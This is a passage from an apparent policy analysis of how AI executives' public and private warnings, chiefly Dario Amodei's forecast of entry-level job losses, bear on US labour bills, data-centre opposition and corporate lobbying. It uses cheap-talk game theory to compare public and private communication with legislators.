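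Amodei added almost at once that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might therefore cause a big disruption. The Jevons effect takes time, because customers have to discover the cheaper service, employers have to expand and workers have to retrain. If AI improves faster than they can adapt, his original forecast could still come true for several years before the optimistic one does. Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind because of the evidence or found the old warning too politically damaging. Amodei's remarks that day fit a third possibility, that he still thought the forecast plausible but no longer wanted to lead with it.

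In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic policy framework in which it gave no forecast and said "we cannot say how much" displacement there would be. Instead, it described three levels of disruption, with unemployment at about 5 percent, about 10 percent and above any historical peak, and proposed policies for each. Policies for the first level include investment accounts for every American and temporary payments to people who have to take lower-paid work. At the second level, Anthropic would extend unemployment insurance and support rules that control how fast companies replace workers, provided the rules apply to every firm. Taxes on AI use appear only at the third level, in a list of ideas the company was "not yet ready to advocate", although Amodei had called one such tax, the token tax, a reasonable solution in May 2025.

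Other leaders were vaguer than Amodei, or disagreed with him. Musk said in 2024 that "probably none of us will have a job", but he also expected AI and robots to supply whatever people wanted. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that year that could do the work of a mid-level engineer. Altman preferred to stress how prosperous earlier technologies had made people. In September 2025 OpenAI, his company, published *Jobs in the Intelligence Age*, in which it set out a training programme and admitted that it could not predict "X jobs by Y date". In February 2026 Altman accused companies of "AI-washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they were making for other reasons.

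### Who used the forecast

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, the senior minority member of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, used Amodei's forecast most openly. In October 2025, the committee's minority staff cited it twice in *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, both times with a footnote to the Axios interview. They placed it alongside similar statements by Musk, Bill Gates and Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford.

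The staff got their headline figure from a different source, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they asked to rate 15,638 tasks from a federal catalogue of occupations by how far AI and automation could take them over within ten years. They gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its other tasks, converted the result into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied this by the number of people in the occupation. The total was 97 million jobs, including those of 89 percent of fast-food and counter workers and 64 percent of accountants.

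The report's estimates of job losses are weak evidence, because they rest on a language model's opinion of what machines could do and treat tasks that a machine could do as jobs that employers will cut. They leave out the cost of the machines, any growth in demand and any new occupations. The staff conceded that nobody knows what will happen and that their analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT". Four of the five largest projected losses are among fast-food workers, warehouse labourers, shop assistants and shelf stockers, whereas Amodei's forecast concerned junior office staff. He gave the report some authority, but he supplied few of its numbers and probably few of its recommendations, which included a 32-hour week and more than doubling union membership.

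Hawley used the forecast without naming Amodei. On 5 November 2025 he and Senator Mark Warner announced a bill to make employers report layoffs caused by AI. In Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Hawley said that "experts" expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent within five years. The range and the five-year limit match Amodei's forecast, but Hawley left out the possibility that it might happen within one year and attributed the forecast to "experts" instead of one chief executive. This is probably Amodei's most direct influence on a senator promoting a bill, though anyone searching congressional records for his name would miss it. In the same announcement Warner gave no forecast and argued that good policy starts with good data.

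The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) does not mention the forecast. Congress often begins a bill with findings, a list of facts that justify it, but this bill goes straight from its title to the reporting rules. Warner and Hawley also did not rely on any executive when they and seven other senators wrote to the federal statistical agencies on 6 March 2026. In the letter, included in Senator Mark Warner's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Better Federal Data on AI's Impact* (2026), the senators described "an uncertain picture", with some evidence pointing to job losses and some to growth.

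Warner was much less cautious at a conference for policymakers and technology executives later that month. He offered to bet anyone in the audience that unemployment among new graduates, then 5.6 percent, would reach 30 or 35 percent within two years. He also said Amodei and Altman were "literally consciously pulling back on their predictions" because of the disruption ahead. Warner thought they were now understating the danger in public, so their softer language had not reassured him. Critics usually accuse them of the opposite, exaggerating to advertise their products. Munis contrasted Warner's bet with a survey in which finance chiefs expected companies to lose only about 0.4 percent of jobs that year, roughly 502,000.

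Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a similar policy without citing Amodei's number. He published his plan, AI for America, on the day Amodei spoke in Washington in September 2025. The announcement, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, predicted up to 12 million "job transitions" by 2030 as demand for labour grows in some fields and shrinks in others. This is a milder claim than Amodei's, because people can change occupations without becoming unemployed. Kelly also said at the Axios event that AI might put millions of people out of work, and he wanted AI companies to pay into a fund for workers. Amodei also wanted the companies to pay. Kelly's plan was ready before that day's speech, but Amodei's forecast was almost four months old by then, so the timing does not show whether it influenced him.

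A hearing in July 2026 drew on other evidence. The Senate HELP subcommittee on employment was considering a bill by its chair, the Indiana Republican Jim Banks, to improve data on AI and work. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) quoted four witnesses, from a university research centre, a think tank and two workforce organisations, and reported that the panel largely played down mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said early evidence did not show broad job losses from AI. Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, thought the greater danger was the loss of junior jobs in which people learn a career. Banks still supported his bill, and the witnesses also wanted better data.

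### From counting jobs to paying for them

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the British research organisation GovAI, found six bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 that dealt explicitly with AI's effects on the labour market. Most of their provisions concerned collecting data or training workers. GovAI doubted that anyone could reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or expand training quickly enough if job losses came fast.

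The Hawley–Warner bill shows why it is difficult to attribute layoffs to AI. Listed companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off for reasons "substantially due" to AI, how many they had hired or were retraining because of it, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. These reports would be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would publish summaries within 60 days of the quarter's end and decide by regulation which private companies to include. A company that cut 500 jobs after a bad year, while also buying AI software, would have to judge for itself how many of the cuts were substantially due to AI. Companies might report too many if Altman is right about AI-washing, or too few if reporting brings bad publicity.

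Banks and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, have proposed a broader bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would add questions to federal surveys, create a research hub in the Labor Department and develop benchmarks of which tasks AI can automate. It would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Kelly, Banks and Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, later proposed updating several existing surveys and asking businesses about AI every quarter for ten years. *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*, the announcement from Kelly's office, includes support from former heads of the Bureau of Labor Statistics but no forecast from an executive.

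Bills in the second half of 2026 would spend more. In August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill against mass unemployment caused by AI (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which would use an excise tax on AI tokens to pay for work in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. The tax resembles one Amodei had suggested 15 months earlier, but the idea may not have come from Amodei, since Sanders's staff had proposed a robot tax in the meantime. By August Anthropic had moved token taxes to its list of ideas for further study.

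Senator Mark Kelly turned his plan into a bill in September. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund for workers, job seekers and communities, funded by the companies that benefit most from AI. Kelly's published list of endorsements (2026) includes the president of the Teamsters union and Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft.

A month later Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed new national standards for unemployment benefits. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that people could receive benefits for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, instead of the current standard of up to 26 weeks. Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, is a co-sponsor.

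| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main measure | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley, Warner | Quarterly reports on jobs lost and gained through AI | In Senate committee since November 2025; House bill of the same name introduced June 2026 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks, Hickenlooper | Better data; disclosure of AI's part in mass layoffs | Senate subcommittee hearing, July 2026 |
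| AI DATA Act | Kelly, Banks, Young | Modernised federal surveys and an annual report | Introduced 2026 |
| Casar's bill on mass unemployment | Casar | Jobs paid for by a tax on AI tokens | Introduced August 2026 |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly | Trust fund paid for by companies that gain from AI | Introduced September 2026 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden | Longer and broader unemployment benefits | Introduced October 2026 |

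Congress did agree on one small measure. The official explanation accompanying the 2026 appropriations law "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on the economy, including job losses. Agencies face political pressure to follow such explanations but are not legally bound by them. Any of the six bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

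### The forecast against the figures

Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so 10 percent unemployment would put about 10 million more out of work. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly one worker in 800 over the whole period.

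These figures rule out the fastest version of the forecast, in which unemployment reached 10 percent by May 2026. Slower versions are still possible because the five years run until May 2030, but they are harder to believe now that a larger change has to fit into the time that remains. However, Amodei expected companies to replace workers quite suddenly once AI agents were good enough. If that happens, a low unemployment rate 18 months after the forecast would be a poor guide to the rate two years later.

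The Goldman count is too high if companies are AI-washing, and too low if they hide what AI contributed. It also leaves out people who were never hired, and Amodei expected the losses to begin with them. HRD America reported that hiring had stalled, and Palagashvili told the Senate that the data on young workers in the most exposed fields looked more like slower hiring than layoffs. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out, so other economic causes could explain it. Anthropic's framework cites research that found weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. This is the evidence most relevant to the forecast, and the effect is much smaller than the loss of half their jobs.

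Half of entry-level office jobs could disappear while unemployment stayed well below 10 percent. A graduate who cannot find work as a junior analyst may take a job in a café, stay at university or stop looking, and the official rate counts none of these people as unemployed. Employment and pay among people in their early twenties are therefore better measures of the job-loss part of the forecast than the national unemployment rate.

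Low unemployment in 2030 would not prove Amodei wrong, because he said what AI "could" do and gave no probability. If Congress or employers had acted on his warning by then, he could also say that it had worked. Warner's bet on graduate unemployment is easier to check because he gave a number and a deadline of March 2028.

### Why legislators can act on a warning about jobs

Voters can picture losing a job far more easily than losing control of an AI system. Most know someone who has been laid off, and a parent can worry about a child studying accounting. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported that many Americans were worried about their work and that members of Congress were preparing for possible job losses. Unions already represent some of the people at risk and can lobby for a bill, whereas the possible victims of an engineered pandemic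 have no comparable organisation because they could be anyone.

Congress also has committees that routinely handle employment issues. A bill on layoffs goes to the Senate HELP Committee, which has a subcommittee on employment, and Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which deals with unemployment insurance. The committees' staff know the programmes and the agencies that run them. No committee has a comparable role for catastrophic risk from AI, and the executives testified about AI to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 and the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025.

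A reporting rule is a small first step that people can support either because they expect mass unemployment and want early warning, or because they think the fear is exaggerated and want figures to show it. Banks's bill could therefore keep its support even when experts at a hearing doubted its most alarming justification. For the same reason, support for collecting data is poor evidence that legislators believed Amodei's forecast.

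Unemployment insurance is another way for legislators to act before they know whether the forecast is right. Wyden's longer benefits would begin only if the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, so that part of his bill would cost little if the forecast proved false. Anthropic also wants benefits to lengthen automatically when unemployment rises. Legislators could not rely on a similar trigger to protect people from an engineered pathogen, because a law that took effect only after the first deaths might come too late. They have to decide how far to believe the warning about pathogens before they have anything like the unemployment rate to measure.

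These advantages have helped legislators more with introducing bills than with passing them. The parties agree much more readily on counting lost jobs than on taxing companies to pay for the losses, and all the sponsors of Wyden's bill are Democrats. The Hawley–Warner bill had a sponsor from each party and proposed no new tax, but PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 3108 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it at the committee stage.

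## Public or private: the difference and the arguments for each

In 2025, Amodei gave Axios his forecast about office jobs, and senators, job-seekers, investors and rival companies could all read it. If he had given it only to a senator's staff, he could have told investors something different, and nobody could have compared the two versions. Economists who have studied the effect of a wider audience conclude that it can make a speaker more or less honest, depending on what each audience would do if it believed the warning.

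### Who can hear

A public communication is a statement that legislators, voters, investors and rivals can all read or hear. A private communication is one made to officials or their staff that the speaker does not intend other audiences to see or hear. The definition depends on the speaker's intention because people choose their words for the audience they expect.

A witness testifying publicly under oath has more reason to be accurate than a podcast guest does, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But this mainly affects statements of fact, since a prosecutor could hardly prove that a forecast was a lie. Witnesses therefore risk little by misstating what they expect AI to do in three years.

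The closed forums that Schumer ran in 2023 are harder to classify. An executive who trusted everyone present to keep quiet was speaking privately, even if a newspaper later reported the remarks, but one who expected a participant to brief reporters that evening had good reason to speak as if in public. Anonymous briefings are also hard to classify, because they make executives' remarks public without making any executive answer for them. In an August 2026 column, for example, Axios reported that AI chief executives said in private that they could not find a message to shift opinion on data centres fast enough.

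A leaked memo to a senator's office is still a private communication, because the author wrote it for a few readers. Such leaks are therefore unusually good evidence of what companies tell officials in confidence, unless the author planned the leak. A memo to a company's employees falls outside both categories because it was not addressed to officials, but it can show whether the leaders say the same things to their staff.

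An open letter is public even if officials helped the company draft it in private. Anyone measuring the letter's influence has to separate the effect of the drafting from the effect of publication, because a senator who helped write the letter may praise it when it is published without having learned anything from it.

A securities filing is also public, although companies write it for investors. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, noted that the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing warned investors about risks from US government action. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties, so it has reason to make its filings accurate. However, its lawyers will list even remote risks, because omitting one is legally riskier than including it. A risk's inclusion in a prospectus is therefore poor evidence that the company thinks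 it likely.

### What cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a message can be informative even when the sender gives up nothing to send it. In the paper's model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

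Suppose the true risk from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Legislators want to respond to the true level, but a leader always wants them to respond as if it were 10 points higher. Legislators cannot trust an exact figure, because a leader who expected them to believe it would add 10. But they can trust the leader to say whether the risk is above or below 30. If they hear "below 30", they respond as if the risk were 15, the middle of that range, and if they hear "above 30", as if it were 65. A leader who knows the risk is 20 wants a response of 30, which is nearer to 15 than to 65, and so tells the truth. A leader who knows it is 40 wants a response of 50, which is nearer to 65, and also tells the truth.

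The leader can convey less as the gap between what the two sides want grows. If the leader wants a response 20 points too high, the dividing line falls to 10, so "above 10" covers nearly everything. At 25 points the line disappears and legislators learn nothing. According to *Cheap Talk*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything to a listener who shares their interests and nothing to one whose interests are exactly opposed.

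If this describes Amodei's position, a senator may learn little more from his figure of 25 percent than from a rough warning that the risk is serious. But the model leaves out reputation. A person who expects to testify again in two years has a reason to be careful with numbers.

### Adding investors to the audience

Crawford and Sobel's model has one listener, but a chief executive who gives an interview has several. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second listener and compares what each can learn when the sender speaks in private and in public. In one example, a company wants a high bond rating and low wage demands. In private, it would always tell the rating agency that business was good and the union that business was bad, so neither should believe it. When both are listening, the company has reasons to lie in opposite directions, and these may cancel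 out.

The same can happen with warnings about AI. Suppose a leader gains 2 if legislators believe that the risk is high, whether or not it really is, perhaps because they then take the leader's advice more seriously. If investors believe it, they sell their shares, and the leader loses 1 if the risk really is high and 3 if it is low.

| Leader's gain or loss | Risk is high | Risk is low |
|---|---|---|
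| Legislators believe "high" | +2 | +2 |
| Investors believe "high" | −1 | −3 |
| Total for saying "high" in public | +1 | −1 |
| Total for saying "low" in public | 0 | 0 |

In private, the leader tells legislators "high" and investors "low", whichever is true, so neither group learns anything. In public, the leader has to give both groups the same answer. Saying "high" gains the leader 1 if it is true and loses 1 if it is false, while saying "low" always yields 0, so the leader does best by telling the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

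The result depends on a false warning costing the leader more than a true one. This is plausible because, if the risk is high, an accident or new regulation will probably reduce the company's value anyway, so the leader loses little by admitting it early. A false alarm throws away value that the company would have kept. But if investors' reaction cost the leader 1 in both cases, the leader would always say "high", and if it cost 3 in both cases, the leader would never say it. Either way, legislators would learn nothing from what the leader said, even though warning them was costly.

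Investors might also reward talk of danger, because only a very capable system could be so dangerous. If their belief in a high risk adds 1 to the leader's payoff, a public warning brings 3 whether it is true or false, so the leader always gives it and legislators should ignore it. People who dismiss the warnings as advertising have this version in mind.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, raised the problem of the two audiences with Amodei in October 2026, when Anthropic was about to list its shares. According to Stan, Moreno could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that the product could "lead to their extinction". Moreno also wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. The shares were listed on 19 November, and In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket* called it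 the largest initial public offering. Investors had heard the warnings for years and still bought the shares, so the warnings probably cost Anthropic less than the example assumes, though nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

A leader may also do better by saying nothing in public. Suppose legislators are already worried enough to act as if the risk is high, while investors are calm. In the worked example, the leader then gets 2 by staying silent and 1 by giving a true public warning. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who must choose which of two employees to promote and wants to keep both. Telling them the truth would make one leave, so the boss reveals nothing.

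This may help explain why Amodei and Altman both toned down their statements about jobs as their companies moved toward stock market listings, a change Ma (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Low unemployment could also explain it.

These models are much simpler than politics, but some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the models predict. Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* tested such games in a laboratory. Senders conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages, and adding a second audience changed what the sender told the first. The theory's results also depend on its assumptions. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker with reason to be honest to each audience in private will also be honest in public. McLean's *A Cheap Talk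 Game with Multiple Audiences* (2008) allowed three possible states of affairs instead of two and found cases where private talk was informative but no public statement was credible.

### The case for warning in public

People who want AI leaders to warn publicly usually argue that legislators respond to pressure from voters, that private warnings are easy to ignore or deny, and that citizens are entitled to know what the people building AI think it may do to them.

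The political scientist Ken Kollman examined the first premise in *Outside Lobbying* (1998). Outside lobbying means mobilising constituents to put pressure on legislators, instead of approaching them directly. It can show legislators how much voters care about an issue, and it can make more voters care. A legislator who hears from hundreds of worried constituents learns that voters are concerned, which an executive could not credibly claim in a meeting.

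But voters may worry about a different risk from the one the speaker had in mind. In August 2026 Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had welcomed data centres, signed an order imposing strict requirements on their developers. According to Axios, the order covered energy costs, community engagement, jobs, transparency and environmental protection. Voters had put pressure on Shapiro and got a quick response, but nothing on that list would require a developer to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

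Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that people should also be far blunter about their fears. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls a dinner at which guests were encouraged to speak their minds to an elected official. They softened their message, saying only that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied by expressing worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

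Soares's other evidence comes from advance readers of the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This suggests that blunt warnings don't always put off serious people. But most elected officials declined to comment, and endorsing a book is much easier than voting for a law restricting a large industry.

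Soares and a friend who helped write California's SB 1047 drew opposite lessons from the bill's failure. Soares had wanted it to say explicitly that AI could cause extinction and to grant stronger powers. The friend thought it had been slightly too controversial and that weakening it further might have saved it. Soares replied that politicians had treated it as ordinary regulation of a growing industry, because people who expected everyone to die would not ask mainly for annual reports. MIRI concedes that the disagreement is hard to settle from one vetoed bill. The friend later granted that bluntness seemed to work in 2025, but not that it would have worked in 2023.

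Amodei's January 2026 essay has the same problem, because its requests were so modest that a legislator could reasonably infer he did not quite believe its warning of catastrophe. He did not say until June that he had asked for what seemed politically possible.

Soares also gives some support to the second premise, that private warnings are easy to ignore. Several members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. Since only Soares heard their views, nobody can hold them to those views. Similarly, a legislator who received a private warning can later say that nobody foresaw the danger. That is harder to do after a public warning, but Altman's request for a licensing agency showed that public warnings are not much harder to ignore.

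Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, founders of the AI company Conjecture, make a moral argument for candour in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They consider hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people to be lying, even if every sentence is true. They say, without naming anyone, that many leaders of AI companies admit privately that progress towards AGI should stop in a saner world, but won't say so publicly because it would hurt them in the race to build it. They also argue that each leader who stays silent makes honesty harder for others, since people who call for a halt keep hearing that hardly anyone agrees with them.

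Several readers objected in the comments on the essay. One argued that a person can campaign for fewer nuclear weapons without adding each time that world peace would be better. This commenter also did not think a halt was necessary. They estimated the chance of doom at about 35 percent, falling to 25 percent if the president ordered a pause in building larger models, 5 percent with a good regulator, and 3 percent with a decade-long international halt to all AI progress. Someone with these views can sincerely campaign for a regulator without hiding anything important, because they think the regulator would achieve most of what a halt would.

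Another commenter, who had interviewed people working in AI policy, said that many of them talk about biological weapons although they worry more about AI taking over, because legislators find weapons easier to take seriously. The commenter called this omission, and would call it a lie only if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they understated the risk. This rule is easier to follow than Leahy and Alfour's, since nobody can volunteer everything they believe. Altman's reply about jobs at the 2023 hearing is a borderline case, because Blumenthal had suggested that answer.

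The third premise, that leaders owe citizens candour, does not depend on the other two. If people have a right to know about a danger others impose on them, leaders should warn them even when Congress will do nothing. Amodei seems to accept something like this. He wrote in August 2026 that "honesty is the right thing on the merits", as Ma reported, and added that it probably does no harm to public trust. The duty has limits, since citizens may be entitled to know that a model can help make a pathogen but not to see the instructions.

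### The case for private persuasion

In a private meeting, an executive can explain details to legislative staff that wouldn't fit into an interview. According to the newsletter Newcomer, Anthropic has proposed limiting regulation to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. To judge these thresholds, a staff member needs to know how much computing power current models take, how quickly training is becoming more efficient and which companies fall just below the line. In private, the staff member can ask basic questions without embarrassment, and the executive can admit uncertainty.

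Some details also have to stay secret. A company that finds a serious flaw in widely used software, or learns from a test that a model can fill in a missing step in making a virus, should tell the government before criminals find out. The need to protect such details is a poor reason to keep the conclusion private, because announcing that a model is dangerous reveals much less than explaining how.

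Private talks can also keep an issue out of party politics. In August 2026 David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI, attacked Amodei's preferred regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that industries from restaurants to cars have stayed competitive under safety rules. After such an exchange, a Republican who agrees with Amodei appears to side against a prominent ally of the president. In a closed meeting, the same Republican could ask questions and change position without public scrutiny. But a legislator who wants to sponsor a bill must eventually defend it in public.

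People who work behind the scenes also say they need to protect their access. Leahy and Alfour often heard this defence from people who said they were playing an "inside game" and had to be tactical to gain influence. It may be a real concern for a small advocacy group that depends on the goodwill of a few offices, but it is less convincing for the head of a leading AI company, whom governments need to talk to. Amodei, for example, was at the White House in late September 2026 after years of public warnings.

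The two-audience model supports private talk in one situation. Suppose legislators' mistakes in either direction would hurt a leader's company, so the leader gains 1 whenever they believe the truth. The leader loses 3 if investors believe that the risk is high. In private, the leader will be honest with legislators. In public, a true warning of high risk would bring a net loss of 2, so the leader always says that the risk is low, and legislators lose information they could have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion and give the example of treaty negotiators, who might do nothing but posture for voters at home if they had to make every statement publicly.

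The example in which the leader is honest in private relies on quite different numbers from the first example, in which the leader wanted legislators to believe the risk was high whether or not it was. A legislator at a confidential briefing therefore needs to know whether the company would gain from misleading them. This is hard to find out, and the company's choice of a private meeting is ambiguous evidence, because it might be protecting a secret or telling its investors something different. Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer when someone says privately what they could have said publicly.

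Alfour suggests asking the speaker to repeat the claim in front of others. In a follow-up essay, *On Lies and Liars*, he argues that moving a conversation into public makes it much harder to give "different versions to different people". He adds that someone who loses an argument in private faces no consequences and can prepare a better answer for next time. His advice works well for general claims about risk but not for secrets, so legislators could reasonably expect a company to state its conclusions publicly and keep private meetings for evidence that it cannot safely publish.

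Private persuasion also tends to favour business, whether or not business is right. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied fights over corporate takeover rules. He found that managers usually get their way when few voters are paying attention, because politicians then rely on their expertise, and that they lose much of this advantage once the public starts to care. Low public attention helps a company with good technical advice, but it also helps one that wants weak rules or rules that shut out its rivals. Public warnings by AI executives are therefore unusual, since they draw voters into a subject on which legislators might otherwise have heard mainly from the companies.

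### Did the warnings turn Americans against AI?

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker accused Amodei of making the public hostile to AI. Kahn reported that Baker, speaking on the *All-In* podcast that Sacks co-hosts, linked this hostility to the opposition to data centres and feared that America would lose its lead in AI as a result. Baker wrote on X that Amodei should become "a more positive advocate for his own industry", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist*.

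Amodei replied on 15 August that he thought he had given risks and benefits about equal weight, and he blamed social media for circulating his gloomiest remarks. In a passage that Willison reproduced, he agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but attributed it to "a crisis of trust" that went back decades. He said people suspected that companies and governments were looking for a new way to "screw them over", and that curing cancer would change their minds but advertisements about curing it would not. He thought critics should complain that AI companies had not yet delivered on their promises.

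Baker's accusation is that Amodei's warnings made people dislike AI, and that this dislike makes them oppose data centres. Pollsters have much more evidence on the second claim. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their area, 48 percent of them strongly. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

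In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views on data centres in their own words. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*, about half of the opponents mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* also reported that most people expected harm to the environment and local resources, although few said they knew a lot about data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* concluded that anti-AI sentiment was not the main cause of opposition and that political affiliation made little difference.

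This is fairly strong evidence that people would resist data centres even if no executive had mentioned extinction. A large building that raises electricity bills and makes constant noise will have opponents whatever its computers do. But the reasons people give pollsters are not always their main reasons for objecting. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may also mention water, because the question was about a nearby building. The same person might have tolerated the noise if they had liked the company that owned the building.

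If Amodei's warnings contributed to the revolt, they most likely did so by making people fear for their jobs. Axios listed that fear among the causes, alongside bills, water and the size of the buildings. Amodei has written, in a passage quoted by Newcomer, that anger at data centres is "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". If he is right, his defence is weaker, because he did more than any other AI executive to publicise a forecast of mass unemployment. He would have to argue that people would have been just as anxious without it. They might have been, because they could also see layoffs in the news and AI doing parts of their own work.

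Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that opinion of data centres worsened between January and September 2026. Amodei published his long essay on AI's dangers that January, but he had been giving similar warnings since 2023, and companies were building many more data centres in 2026, so the timing doesn't show whether his warnings caused the change. A better test would compare people who had heard his warnings with similar people who had not, or ask people about two equally large and noisy data centres, only one of which runs AI.

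Such a result alone would not show that Amodei should have kept quiet. If the risks are as serious as he thinks, the public is better informed for being more worried, and a cheerful campaign would have misled people. Baker's complaint is much stronger if the risks are small, or if people who heard a warning about AI models ended up fighting over electricity and water instead. Amodei can reasonably say that he did not choose those issues, but a leader who warns the public to pressure legislators has to expect voters to choose for themselves which issues to press.

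## What companies tell legislators in private

Outsiders seldom learn what a company says to legislators in private. American law requires companies to report that they lobbied, but not what they asked for. Other information comes from leaks, freedom-of-information requests and the recollections of people who attended the meetings, most of whom favor one side of the debate.

### What a lobbying report contains

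The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that employ lobbyists to file a report every quarter. Each report gives the company's total spending on lobbying, its lobbyists' names, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It leaves out which legislators they met and what position they took. A company that lists the FRONTIER Act may have wanted Congress to pass the bill, weaken it or drop it.

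Lobbying reports also usually leave out chief executives. The law counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their work for a client on lobbying, so Altman can spend a day meeting party leaders without being named in OpenAI's report.

According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards and other issues between April and June 2026. They met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials. The lobbying filing does not specify which safety standards Anthropic wanted.

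In the same three months, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Google's parent Alphabet $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. Meta again spent more than any other large technology company in the third quarter, with a total of $5.9 million, according to Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

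Anthropic and OpenAI started with much lower spending. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies total only $4.4 million. POGO may have included fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

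These totals cover all of a company's lobbying. Alphabet's 111 lobbyists and Meta's 86 also work on issues such as antitrust and children's safety. Meta's lobbying budget is three times Anthropic's, but it may not spend three times as much on lobbying about frontier AI.

### A paper for Brussels

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent European Union officials a seven-page paper on the draft AI Act. *Time* magazine obtained the paper from the European Commission through a freedom-of-information request and published it in June 2023. The draft law placed heavy obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and some officials wanted to treat general-purpose models the same way. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

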